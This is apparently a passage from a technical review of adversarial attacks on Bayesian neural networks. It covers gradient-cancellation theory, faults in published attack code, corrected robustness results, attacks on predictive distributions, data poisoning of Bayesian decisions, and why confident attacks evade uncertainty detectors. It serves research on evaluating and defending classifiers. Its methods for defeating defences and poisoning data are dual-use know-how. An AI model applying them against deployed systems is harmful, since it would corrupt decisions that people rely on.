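Carbone and colleagues extend this to curved manifolds. If a network has off-manifold gradient $\mathbf{v}$ at some input, we can add a smooth function that is zero on the manifold, falls to zero a short distance from the input, and has off-manifold gradient $-2\mathbf{v}$ at the input. The sum agrees with the original network on all the data but has off-manifold gradient $-\mathbf{v}$ at that input. A wide enough network can approximate this sum arbitrarily closely. If the prior assigns both networks the same density, they also have the same posterior density, and their off-manifold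 gradients should cancel in the average.

The last step has a gap, because the posterior can put more probability near a network than near its partner. If it puts probability 0.6 on $c=1$ and 0.4 on $c=-1$, both networks have partners, but the average gradient is 0.2. A uniform prior over weights doesn't prevent this, because many weight settings can produce nearly the same function, and some functions have more such settings than others. The partner is also built for one attacked input, and a different input may need a different partner. Bortolussi and colleagues describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture, and note that it requires the networks with a given gradient to have the same total probability as those with the opposite gradient.

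### The proof for Gaussian processes

They close the gap by working with Gaussian processes. The posterior mean from the introduction can be written as a weighted sum of kernel values:

$$\mu(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

The coefficients $\alpha_i$ don't depend on $x$, so the gradient with respect to $x$ acts only on the kernel. Differentiation is linear, so averaging the gradient over the posterior gives the gradient of the posterior average.

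Assume that all the data lie in a linear subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. Let $v$ be a unit vector at right angles to it, so $v^\top x_i=0$ for every training input. For a dot-product kernel, $k(x,x')=g(x^\top x')$ with $g$ some smooth function, the slope of the mean in direction $v$ is

$$v^\top\nabla\mu(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,g'(x^\top x_i)\,\underbrace{(v^\top x_i)}_{=\,0}=0.$$

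The proof holds for any number of training points, any labels and any noise level. For this kernel it also holds when $x$ is off the subspace, so the mean doesn't change however far an attacker moves $x$ in direction $v$.

Kernels that depend on the distance between inputs give terms containing $v^\top(x-x_i)$ instead, which vanish only when $x$ is in the subspace. With the exponential kernel from the introduction, moving a distance $t$ off the subspace multiplies the mean by $e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}$, so the mean shrinks towards zero but never changes sign.

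A fully connected BNN of infinite width has a kernel of the form $g(x^\top x,\;x^\top x',\;x'^\top x')$. Differentiating in direction $v$ gives

$$2\,(v^\top x)\,D_1 g+(v^\top x')\,D_2 g,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are derivatives with respect to the first and second arguments. Both terms vanish when $x$ and $x'$ are in the subspace. The posterior of a BNN also converges to that of the matching GP as width grows, so the average output gradient of the network converges to zero.

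In classification, the posterior over the score is no longer Gaussian, but its mean is still a weighted sum of the kernel values $k(x,x_i)$ with weights that don't depend on $x$, so the same derivation applies.

Bortolussi and colleagues say that the result also covers convolutional networks, with a kernel that weights the products of individual pixels differently. That needs a stronger assumption than the one they state, because a weighted sum $\sum_j c_j v_j x'_j$ generally isn't zero even when $v^\top x'=\sum_j v_j x'_j$ is.

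### A linear example

Suppose a classifier computes the score $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and converts it to the probability of class 1 with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$. In the training data $x_2$ is always 0, so the weight $w_2$ has no effect on the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior, $N(0,1)$.

If we treat $w_1$ as known, every network in the posterior gives class 1 a probability of 0.95 on a test input with $x_2=0$ and $w_1x_1=3$. If an attacker raises $x_2$ to 4, a network with $w_2=-1$ has a new score of $3-4=-1$, so its probability for class 1 falls to 0.27 and its label flips. The label flips for every network with $w_2<-0.75$, which is about 23% of the posterior. The others keep the right label, and half of all the networks in the posterior become more confident in it.

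Over the whole posterior, the score now has mean 3 and variance 16. A standard formula, the probit approximation, gives the averaged probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}\right]\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{3}{\sqrt{1+16\pi/8}}=1.11.$$

This is about 0.75, so the averaged label doesn't flip. Moving $x_2$ to 20 lowers the probability to 0.56, and no move in $x_2$ takes it below one half. Lowering $x_2$ has the same effect as raising it, so the averaged probability peaks at $x_2=0$ and its gradient there is zero. An attacker who follows the gradient of the average therefore gets no direction, even though each sampled network has a nonzero gradient.

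But a single network can remove this vulnerability, rather than only cancel it as averaging does, if training penalises large weights. A nonzero $w_2$ only adds to the penalty, so the best value is $w_2=0$. The score then stays at 3 and the probability at 0.95 wherever the attacker moves $x_2$.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that the same contrast arises in deep networks. They consider a fully connected network whose first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors of equal variance. If the training data never vary in some direction, the posterior for the corresponding combination of first-layer weights is the same as its prior and independent of all other parameters. The single most probable setting of the weights, which ordinary training with a weight penalty approximates, sets that combination to zero.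 In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the HMC samples followed the prior almost exactly in the directions where the images barely vary, while the penalised network had weights near zero there. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation damaged the accuracy of the Bayesian average but hardly affected the single network. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

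Averaging can make a classifier much less accurate on corrupted images. On coarsely pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, a 20-layer network averaged over HMC samples reached 44% accuracy, against 69% for a single penalised network, even though the average was more than 5 points better on clean images. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior whose variance in each direction is proportional to how much the training images vary in that direction, plus a small constant. Networks sampled from the resulting posterior have small weights in directions where the training images barely vary, so their average depends less on cancellation. This prior improved accuracy on most kinds of corrupted image, most clearly on noisy ones.

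### Exact cancellation at finite width

The independence result implies a form of the cancellation theorem for data on a linear subspace. Reversing the sign of the off-subspace part of a network's first-layer weights doesn't change its outputs on the training data, and a Gaussian prior with equal variances gives both versions the same density. Every network in the posterior therefore has a partner with the same posterior density and the opposite off-subspace gradient, and the same partner works for every data point. The average off-subspace output gradient is then zero at any width, provided that the posterior is exact. The off-subspace gradient of the averaged probability is also zero, because each move off the subspace has the same effect on the average as the opposite move.

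This cancellation does not depend on Bayes' rule. Gradient descent changes first-layer weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so without a penalty, the part of the weights that points off the data subspace keeps its random initial value. This makes a single trained network steep in arbitrary directions off the subspace. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) finds that such networks have adversarial examples under standard random initialisation. If many networks are trained from independent Gaussian starting points, however, each starting point and its mirror image are equally likely and lead to mirror-image networks. Their gradients off the subspace therefore cancel in the ensemble average, as they do in the posterior average.

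Carbone and colleagues thought other ensembles would probably share the property, but they ruled out networks trained on resampled data (the bootstrap) because resampling makes the networks vary along the manifold and not off it. That seems right if all the networks start from the same weights. If each network starts from its own random weights, those weights provide the variation off the subspace, and resampling doesn't remove it.

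### Measurements on a line

Bortolussi and colleagues measured the cancellation on a problem with a known manifold. The inputs lie on the line $x_1=x_2$ in a plane, and the task is to predict $0.2x_1^2-x_1$. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sampling the BNNs with HMC and fitting ordinary networks with stochastic gradient descent. They then measured the slope of the output perpendicular to the line at 70 points on it. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that the BNN assumes for the observed values.

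| Training | Width 16 | Width 64 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, $\sigma=0.4$ | 0.0556 | 0.0613 | 0.0132 |
| HMC, $\sigma=0.25$ | 0.0976 | 0.0702 | 0.0359 |
| HMC, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.1127 | 0.0539 | 0.0479 |
| Ordinary training | 0.4337 | 0.2612 | 0.1234 |

The average off-manifold gradient of the BNN with $\sigma=0.4$ is about an eighth of the ordinary network's at width 16 and about a ninth at width 512. Its gradient along the line, which a correct model needs, is around 1.2 at every width, compared with around 1.5 for the ordinary networks. So averaging removes most of the off-manifold gradient while largely preserving the gradient along the line.

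Bortolussi and colleagues take the decline with width as support for their limit theorem, but imperfect sampling could also explain it. The line passes through the origin, so if the two inputs' weights have equal prior variances, the gradient averaged over the exact posterior would be zero at all three widths. Any gradient that remains under HMC must then come from having too few samples or not exploring the whole posterior. The gradients also tend to be larger for small $\sigma$, which the researchers attribute to the loss of uncertainty. Imperfect sampling may explain this too, since a narrower posterior is harder to explore.

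The comparison with ordinary training is also less favourable to the BNN than it looks. A strong enough weight penalty would have driven the ordinary network's off-line gradient to zero, so a value of 0.4337 means that these networks had no weight penalty or one that was too weak. The baseline is a single network with a random slope, and the table doesn't include an average of several such networks.

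In 2020 the group had run a similar test on "half moons", two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. The expected loss gradient shrank as the networks grew and the training set increased to 15,000 points. This is weaker evidence of cancellation, because a better fit shrinks the loss gradient even without it. The group also reported that BNNs resisted attacks on images, but Feng and colleagues overturned those results while accepting the mathematics of the infinite limit.

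### How far the theorem reaches

Bortolussi and colleagues stress that only the average gradient is zero, and that the gradient's variance across networks generally stays above zero. A system that saves computation by answering with a single network drawn from the posterior therefore gets no protection, and in the linear example 23% of such answers would be wrong after the attack. The theorem also assumes the true posterior, and an approximation keeps the cancellation only if it preserves the balance between mirror-image networks. Mean-field variational inference preserves this balance for a pixel that is always zero, because the best choice for a weight that never affects the likelihood is its prior, but there is no guarantee in other cases.

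The subspace has to pass through the origin if the kernel uses dot products. Suppose $x_2$ is always 1 in the training data instead of 0, and the score also has a constant offset $b$. The data then determine only the sum $w_2+b$. If that sum is 2 and both parameters have the prior $N(0,1)$, the posterior mean of $w_2$ is 1. The average gradient in $x_2$ is therefore also 1, and lowering $x_2$ by 4 lowers the average score by 4. A pixel that is white in every training image could create this weakness, and so could the common practice of rescaling images so that black is no longer 0.

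Real data manifolds are presumably curved. Bortolussi and colleagues still expect approximate cancellation, because with many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a curved surface is nearly flat close up. On a circle of radius 1, a training point 0.1 away is only about 0.005 off the tangent line. The argument is plausible for kernels that fade with distance, but less convincing for the kernel of a wide ReLU network, in which distant training points also influence the prediction.

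A more basic limitation is that the theorem describes the gradient at data points, whereas an attacker can choose any point within the budget. The gradient can be zero at a data point even if the classifier is wrong nearby. For example, a network might have 100 ReLU units, where unit $j$ outputs $\max(0,\,1+w_jx_2)$, and a score equal to 4 minus the average of these outputs. The training data have $x_2=0$, where the score is 3 for any weights, so each $w_j$ keeps its prior $N(0,1)$. The average gradient at $x_2=0$ is exactly zero. At $x_2=10$, however, the units output 4.5 on average, because a ReLU keeps large positive values but sets negative ones to zero. The mean score is then $-0.5$, about four-fifths of the networks give the wrong label, and the averaged probability of class 1 is roughly 0.38. The averaged prediction is also wrong at $x_2=-10$.

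Something like this may happen on MNIST. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to sample a fully connected BNN that was 98.3% accurate on clean digits but 23.4% on brightened ones, even with 1,200 samples. Brightening lights up pixels that were black in every training image, but it also changes the other pixels, and the changes are far larger than a normal attack budget allows. PGD can also avoid the zero gradient at a data point by starting from a random point nearby, where the gradient may not be zero.

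FGSM raises a separate problem, which both papers acknowledge. It uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a component of one millionth helps the attacker as much as a component of one. Only exact cancellation would stop it, and averaging finitely many networks never cancels the gradient exactly. In the introduction's example of a linear model with 784 weights of magnitude 0.05, FGSM moved the score by 3.92. Suppose that the data don't vary in any of the 784 pixels, so that the sign of each weight is random from one network to the next. Averaging 100 networks then leaves weights with a typical magnitude of 0.004, and FGSM with the same budget still shifts the average score by about 0.31. Halving that shift takes 400 networks. If the classifier draws a new set of networks for each prediction, the attacker loses this remaining advantage, because the leftover gradient came from the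 old set.

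## What happens when averaged Bayesian predictions are attacked

When gradients cancel in the average, the averaged gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. But attackers can differentiate other quantities, and much of the early evidence that Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) are robust came from attacks that used a poorly chosen one.

### The loss of the average

A BNN picks its label from averaged probabilities. Suppose $M$ sampled networks give the true label the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with mean $\bar p$. The attacker wants to make $\bar p$ small, so the loss to raise is $-\log\bar p$. Its gradient is

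$$\nabla_x(-\log\bar p)=-\frac{\sum_i\nabla_x p_i}{\sum_i p_i}=\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,g_i,\qquad g_i=-\nabla_x\log p_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the loss gradient of network $i$ on its own. A tempting alternative is the plain mean of the $g_i$, which is the gradient of the average loss. The plain mean gives every network equal weight, while the loss of the average weights each network by the probability it still gives the true label.

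Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by up to 0.1, and the classifier averages three sampled networks over two classes. Networks A and B give the true class a probability of 0.8, while network C, which is already wrong, gives it 0.02. The average is 0.54, so the averaged label is right. Brightening the pixel raises the scores of A and B by 5 per unit and lowers C's score by 10 per unit.

| Network | Probability of the true class | Loss gradient | Weight in the mean of the gradients | Weight in the loss of the average |
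|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −1.0 | 0.333 | 0.494 |
| B | 0.80 | −1.0 | 0.333 | 0.494 |
| C | 0.02 | 9.8 | 0.333 | 0.012 |
| Combined gradient | | | 2.6 | −0.87 |

The two combined gradients have opposite signs. An attacker who follows the mean of the gradients brightens the pixel, which raises the averaged probability of the true class from 0.54 to 0.58. An attacker who follows the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction darkens the pixel, which lowers that probability to 0.49 and flips the label. Brightening raises the average loss from 1.45 to 1.73, but only because network C, which was already wrong, becomes more wrong.

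This can happen because the logarithmic loss is convex. The average loss of the individual predictions is therefore never below the loss of the averaged prediction, and it can rise while the averaged prediction still gives the correct label. Feng and colleagues point out that researchers who attack randomised defences had argued since 2018 for using the loss of the averaged prediction.

### Early results in favour of BNNs

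Bortolussi and colleagues attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, using an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. At each step they averaged the loss gradients of 50 sampled networks. The attack columns show the share of test images on which the attack failed.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
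| MNIST | HMC | 0.914 | 0.876 | 0.864 |
| MNIST | Variational inference | 0.974 | 0.623 | 0.508 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.984 | 0.376 | 0.334 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 0.828 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational inference | 0.862 | 0.622 | 0.581 |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 0.891 | 0.510 | 0.410 |

Under PGD attack, HMC is 53 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on MNIST and 23 points more accurate on FashionMNIST, though its clean accuracy is 6 to 7 points lower. The ranking of the methods also fits the theory, since HMC should come closest to the true posterior and is the most robust.

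Bortolussi and colleagues trained more than 1,000 networks with different settings and attacked them with FGSM. The most accurate ordinary networks tended to be the easiest to attack, but among networks sampled with HMC, the more accurate ones were more robust, as were the wider ones. The pattern was less clear for variational inference.

BNNs also held up better against ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients. ZOO changes pixels slightly, queries the classifier, and estimates the slope of the loss from the outputs. The BNNs' better performance against ZOO doesn't quite rule out the explanation that their gradients were merely uninformative, because ZOO estimates a gradient of the same loss. If the classifier's output is so saturated that a small change to a pixel leaves the stored number the same, ZOO's estimate is zero too.

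### Faults in the attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the public code for this group's experiments, including the earlier ones by Carbone and colleagues, and found three faults.

The code averaged gradients when it should have differentiated the loss of the averaged prediction. This seems deliberate, since Bortolussi and colleagues define an attack on a BNN with averaged gradients.

It also applied the softmax twice. The softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Standard attack software takes raw scores and applies the softmax itself, but a BNN's output has already gone through one because a BNN has to average probabilities. With ten classes, a classifier that is certain of the right answer then appears to give it a probability of only 0.23, and one that is certain of a wrong answer appears to give the right one 0.085. This flattens the loss. FGSM and PGD use only the signs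 of the gradient, so a flatter loss doesn't necessarily stop them, and for a single two-class network the signs don't change at all.

The remaining fault was numerical, which Feng and colleagues call overflow. The raw scores were so large that the gradient came out as zero for a large fraction of the images. For example, if one class's score is 110 higher than the others, the other classes have probabilities around $e^{-110}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as 0. PGD then has no gradient to follow, even if the image is easy to attack. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while constructing the perturbations, then tested the perturbed images on the unscaled networks.

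With all three faults corrected, the robust accuracy on MNIST collapsed:

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The reported figures already looked suspect because both methods appeared slightly more accurate under PGD than under FGSM. PGD is an iterated FGSM and should do at least as much damage. The choice of attack matters a great deal in the corrected figures for variational inference, where testing with FGSM alone would suggest that the network survives half of all attacks.

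Feng and colleagues give a budget of 0.3 for the corrected attack but none for the reported figures, so part of the drop could come from a larger budget. The reported 97.0% is also a different measurement from the 0.864 above, which used a budget of 0.1, so this table doesn't show what a correct attack would have done to that network. It is also unclear how much each fault contributed, because the corrected figures come from fixing them all at once.

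Code that some of the same researchers wrote for training robust BNNs allows a cleaner comparison. Feng and colleagues found that it also averaged gradients and applied the softmax twice. With these faults, a network sampled with HMC appeared to have 40% robust accuracy on FashionMNIST at a budget of 0.1. With the faults fixed, Feng and colleagues reported about 6% at the same budget.

### Spectral regularisation

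A separate claim concerned a penalty that was meant to make BNNs more robust. In 2021 Zhang, Hua and colleagues, in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, proposed to penalise the expected spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For a layer with weights $W$, offset $b$ and ReLU units $f$, they proved that a perturbation $\xi$ satisfies

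$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(W(x+\xi)+b)-f(Wx+b)\|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\|W\|_2\,\|\xi\|.$$

A smaller expected norm therefore limits how far a perturbation can move the layer's output on average, but the limit can be loose. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.16 gives a perturbation of length 4.5, so a layer with an expected norm of 2 could still move its output by 9.

In their tests on a fully connected BNN, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 8.97% to 43.69% under FGSM at a budget of 0.16, but only from 4.20% to 9.54% under PGD. They also proved that, for a single linear layer, a training step with the penalty leaves no more epistemic uncertainty than a step without it, and they took this as further evidence of robustness. Gal and Smith argue nearly the reverse, that high epistemic uncertainty away from the data protects the classifier.

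Feng and colleagues found that the test computed each gradient from one randomly sampled network, while the prediction averaged many. The PGD step size was also many thousands of times the perturbation budget, so every step moved each pixel to one end of its allowed range. They switched to the loss of the averaged prediction, removed an extra softmax and cut the step size to a tenth of the budget.

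| Budget | FGSM, original test | FGSM, corrected | PGD, original test | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 44.23% | 24.04% | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| 0.3 | 25.30% | 8.63% | 3.64% | 0.04% |

All these figures are for networks trained with the penalty. Without a matching figure for an unpenalised network under the corrected attack, we can't rule out that the penalty helps a little. But a classifier that gets 4% of images right under attack isn't robust in any useful sense.

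### A new test on three datasets

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Besides HMC, dropout and mean-field variational inference, they tested function-space variational inference, a newer method that compares the posterior and the prior as distributions over functions rather than weights. Their PGD attack took 40 steps with 10 sampled networks per step, and the final prediction averaged 100 sampled networks. The attack budgets are commonly used ones, and all figures are percentages.

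| Method | MNIST, budget 0.3: clean | FGSM | PGD | FashionMNIST, budget 0.1: clean | PGD | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255: clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26 | 21.44 | 0.57 | 92.33 | 6.73 | – | – |
| Dropout | 99.39 | 10.19 | 0.52 | 93.04 | 5.37 | 94.12 | 4.23 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99.21 | 2.60 | 0.64 | 92.58 | 5.50 | 94.75 | 5.25 |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.27 | 41.94 | 0.60 | 92.58 | 5.45 | 93.48 | 5.18 |
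| Ordinary training | 99.34 | 37.18 | 1.10 | 92.27 | 8.02 | 93.46 | 4.74 |

Under PGD, every method does worse than random guessing, which would get 10% right. The ordinary network is slightly ahead on MNIST and FashionMNIST, though the gaps are too small to mean much. The FGSM ranking is again misleading. On MNIST, function-space inference looks 16 times as robust as mean-field inference under FGSM, but both classify less than 1% of images correctly under PGD.

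Feng and colleagues repeated the attacks at smaller budgets, with many settings for training and priors. Budgets as large as those above might break every network that lacks special training, which would hide a real Bayesian advantage at smaller ones. Robust accuracy varied a great deal with the settings and the random seed, but BNNs had no marked advantage over ordinary networks. This variation also weakens the comparison of 0.864 with 0.334 at a budget of 0.1, because each training method had only one configuration.

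The HMC result matters most for the theory, but it is also the least secure. The network had about 100,000 parameters and was trained on 10,000 images. Feng and colleagues discarded 100 samples and kept another 100, with 20 short steps per sample, whereas Izmailov and colleagues took 70,248 steps per sample for their larger network. A chain this short may have explored only a small part of the posterior. The description of these settings also gives an accuracy of around 96%, not the 99.26% in the results, so it is unclear which run the results come from. Feng and colleagues leave open how robust larger BNNs are under HMC.

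Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem about cancelling gradients, only the experiments that seemed to confirm it. The theorem and their test results can both be right, because the tests attack finite, approximate networks some distance away from the data points. The tests do refute the common assumption that the BNNs people can train are robust without further measures. Feng and colleagues identify several papers that treated this assumption as a known fact.

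### How to test a Bayesian classifier

From these failures Feng and colleagues drew up a list of recommendations, which amounts to the following:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, not the average of the losses.
2. Check that the softmax acts only once between the raw scores and the loss.
3. Fix the normalisation layers, which otherwise let the prediction for one image depend on the other images in the batch, but leave dropout and other random components on.
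4. Monitor the gradients during the attack. If they shrink to zero, suspect the arithmetic before crediting the defence.
5. Increase the budget until the classifier breaks. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image uniformly grey, so accuracy well above chance at that point means that the attack is faulty. It can then help to attack a single network, or a few fixed samples, in place of freshly sampled ones.
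6. If PGD fails, try a stronger suite such as AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence.
7. Fit the attack to the whole system. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, the attack should target the uncertainty too.

Studies in 2025 only partly met this list. Bortolussi and colleagues tested FGSM, PGD, ZOO and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is another gradient method. But their attack still averaged gradients, PGD ran for only 15 steps, and the main comparison used one budget per dataset. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) compared the confidence of an ordinary network with that of a random-set network, which assigns belief to sets of classes and isn't Bayesian in the sense used here. It used MNIST images attacked with FGSM at budgets of 0.01 and 0.05, at most a sixth of the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues used. Confidence under a one-step attack at such a budget is little evidence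 of what a stronger attacker could do.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that researchers should report robust accuracy as a curve over all perturbation budgets and for several norms, because which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the budget. When they moved the budget away from the standard value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the $L_2$ ranking. They also object that AutoAttack uses a fixed set of attacks and doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. Their alternative runs a pool of attacks that each search for the smallest successful perturbation, and keeps the smallest one found for each image. In $L_2$ it matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences with 4,000 passes through the network, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

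None of these defences was Bayesian, and such a test takes much more computation on a BNN because each pass has to be repeated for every sampled network. With 10 samples per step, 4,000 passes become 40,000. A curve would still have made results at 0.1 and 0.3 much easier to compare.

### Attacks on the predictive distribution

An attacker may want to move a model's expected prediction to a chosen target rather than cause a wrong label. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) gives the example of a winery that reports slightly altered chemical measurements so that a rating agency overvalues its wine. Another attacker might want to reshape the whole posterior predictive distribution, for example to make a forecast look less certain without changing its mean.

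To shift an expected value $\mu(x')$ to a target $G^*$, the attacker minimises $(\mu(x')-G^*)^2$ within the budget. The gradient is $2(\mu(x')-G^*)\nabla\mu(x')$, and the attacker can only estimate $\mu(x')$ and $\nabla\mu(x')$ from samples. Arce and colleagues use separate samples for each factor because shared errors would bias the product.

To reshape the whole prediction, the attacker chooses a target distribution $\pi_A$ over the outcomes and minimises its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior predictive. The gradient is

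$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_w\,\nabla_{x'}\,p(y\mid x',w)}{\mathbb{E}_w\,p(y\mid x',w)}\right].$$

This is the same ratio of averages as in the loss of the average. If $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on one wrong label, the method reduces to an attack that pushes the averaged prediction towards that label.

A ratio of two sample averages is slightly biased, even when each average is unbiased. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by starting with an estimate from a few samples and adding randomly chosen corrections. Each correction is the difference between an estimate from one sample and the mean of the estimates from its two halves. Feng and colleagues used no such correction, and ten networks per step were enough to break every classifier they tried, so the correction probably matters more for reaching a precise target than for causing an error.

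For the wine data, Arce and colleagues used a BNN with a single hidden layer of three units. A perturbation of length 0.7 in the 11 measurements raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9. An attacker who had the data but assumed the wrong architecture did almost as well as one with white-box knowledge, and an attacker with a third of the data still moved the expected value most of the way to its target. These results are only suggestive because the network was so small.

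In Bayesian linear regression with known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive variance at $x$ is $\sigma^2+x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x$, where $\Lambda^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance of the coefficients. An attacker can increase the second term, the epistemic uncertainty, by moving the input away from the data, but cannot change the noise. Because the epistemic term shrinks as data accumulate, Arce and colleagues expected an attack on the variance to fail with a large training set, and used just 10 observations. Even then, a perturbation of length 1 was not enough to quadruple the variance at a point close to the data.

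In image classification, the same attack was much more effective. Arce and colleagues trained a small BNN on MNIST by variational inference and raised its predictive entropy on genuine digits with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, less than a fifth of the $L_2$ norm of a 0.1 change to every pixel. Its predictions on the digits were then about as uncertain as those on images of letters, which were not in its training data. They could also lower the entropy on the letters, but this took larger perturbations.

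### Attacks on the training data

All these attacks leave the posterior as it is. An attacker with access to the training data can corrupt the posterior itself, which researchers call poisoning. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who can only delete or duplicate a few observations. If observation $i$ counts $w_i$ times, with 0 for a deletion and 2 for a duplicate, the posterior mean of any quantity $h(\theta)$ changes at the rate

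$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[h(\theta)]}{\partial w_i}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(h(\theta),\,\log p(x_i\mid\theta)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the observation and the covariance is over the current posterior. The attacker can estimate this from posterior samples and so find the observations whose removal would help most. Earlier poisoning attacks of this kind required the attacker to specify a complete target posterior, but here a few posterior means are enough, or just the decision that should change.

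Naveiro and colleagues give an example that uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota. A regulator must decide whether to treat a new home in Lake County, which would cost 2,000. Under the model, the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so treatment is worthwhile. The attacker lowers this estimate to 1,976 and reverses the decision by deleting the data for seven homes, all in other counties. This works because the model shares information between counties, which normally makes its estimates more accurate. Naveiro and colleagues chose a county where the decision was close, and they tested regression and hierarchical models, not image classifiers. But averaging over the posterior doesn't defend against such an attack, because every model in the average was fitted to the same altered data.

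## Using uncertainty to detect attacked inputs

Feng and colleagues found in tests that PGD changes nearly all of a BNN's predicted labels. A classifier could still be safe to use under attack if its uncertainty were high whenever its prediction was wrong, because the system using it could then ignore those predictions.

### Rejecting uncertain inputs

The usual way to use uncertainty against attacked inputs is selective prediction. For each input, the system computes an uncertainty score, such as the entropy of the averaged prediction, and answers only if the score is below a threshold. It passes the remaining inputs to a person or a slower, safer procedure.

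A lower threshold rejects more inputs, which raises accuracy on the accepted inputs if errors tend to have high scores. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean images correctly and 100 attacked images wrongly, so its accuracy is 50% without rejection. Rejecting the 50 most uncertain images raises accuracy to 100/150, or 67%, if all 50 are attacked, but lowers it to 50/150, or 33%, if all 50 are clean. If the score is unrelated to the attack, accuracy stays at about 50%.

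To get a single number, Feng and colleagues average this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. For an even mix of clean and attacked inputs, they put the worst possible average at 12.5%, random rejection at 50% and the ideal at 87.5%. The two extremes assume that accuracy changes in a straight line until the system has rejected half the inputs. It actually follows a curve, since a straight line would give 75% and 25% in the example. At rejection rate $r$ the ideal accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$ up to $r=0.5$ and 1 after that, so the ideal average is

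$$\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr+0.5=0.847,$$

and by the same reasoning the worst is 0.153. The correction is small, but it means that some of the scores below are as bad as they can be.

Testing on an even mix of attacked and clean inputs also makes a detector look more useful than it would be in practice, because real attacks are presumably rare. Suppose a detector catches 60% of attacked inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of clean ones. If attackers alter one input in 1,000, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector rejects 60 attacked ones and 4,995 clean ones, so only about one rejection in 84 is correct. A review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), relays the advice that researchers should report both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

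### Why a confident error gets through

The mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the averaged prediction:

$$I(y;w\mid x,\mathcal{D})\;\le\;H\big[p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})\big].$$

If the averaged prediction is confident, the right-hand side is small, so the mutual information must be too, whether or not the prediction is correct. With ten classes, the mutual information can be at most 2.30 nats. Once an attacker has raised the averaged probability of a wrong class to 0.9, that limit drops to 0.54. It is 0.078 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.010 at 0.999. A threshold low enough to catch an attack that reaches 0.999 would also reject any clean image on which the networks disagree slightly.

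An attacker may be able to evade the detector without targeting uncertainty, because pushing the averaged prediction far into the wrong class also lowers every uncertainty score of this kind. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the prediction near 50:50, where entropy is high, so detectors look best against weak attacks.

Smith and Gal (2018), who also proved the theorem about ideal classifiers, point out this side effect in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. The defence works only if the networks disagree at every wrong answer that the attacker can reach, a condition the theorem assumes.

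Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Florian Tramèr showing that a reliable detector of attacked inputs can be turned into a robust classifier, though one far too slow to run. Suppose a system accepts every clean input and never accepts a wrong label within distance $\epsilon$ of one. If an attacker moves a clean input by at most $\epsilon/2$, the classifier can search all points within $\epsilon/2$ of the attacked input for one that the system accepts, and output that point's label. The search must succeed because the original input is among these points, and the label is right because any accepted point lies within $\epsilon$ of the original. A reliable detector for attacks of size up to 0.3 therefore implies a robust classifier for attacks of size up to 0.15, so a claim to have such a detector deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have the classifier.

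### Early claims and replies

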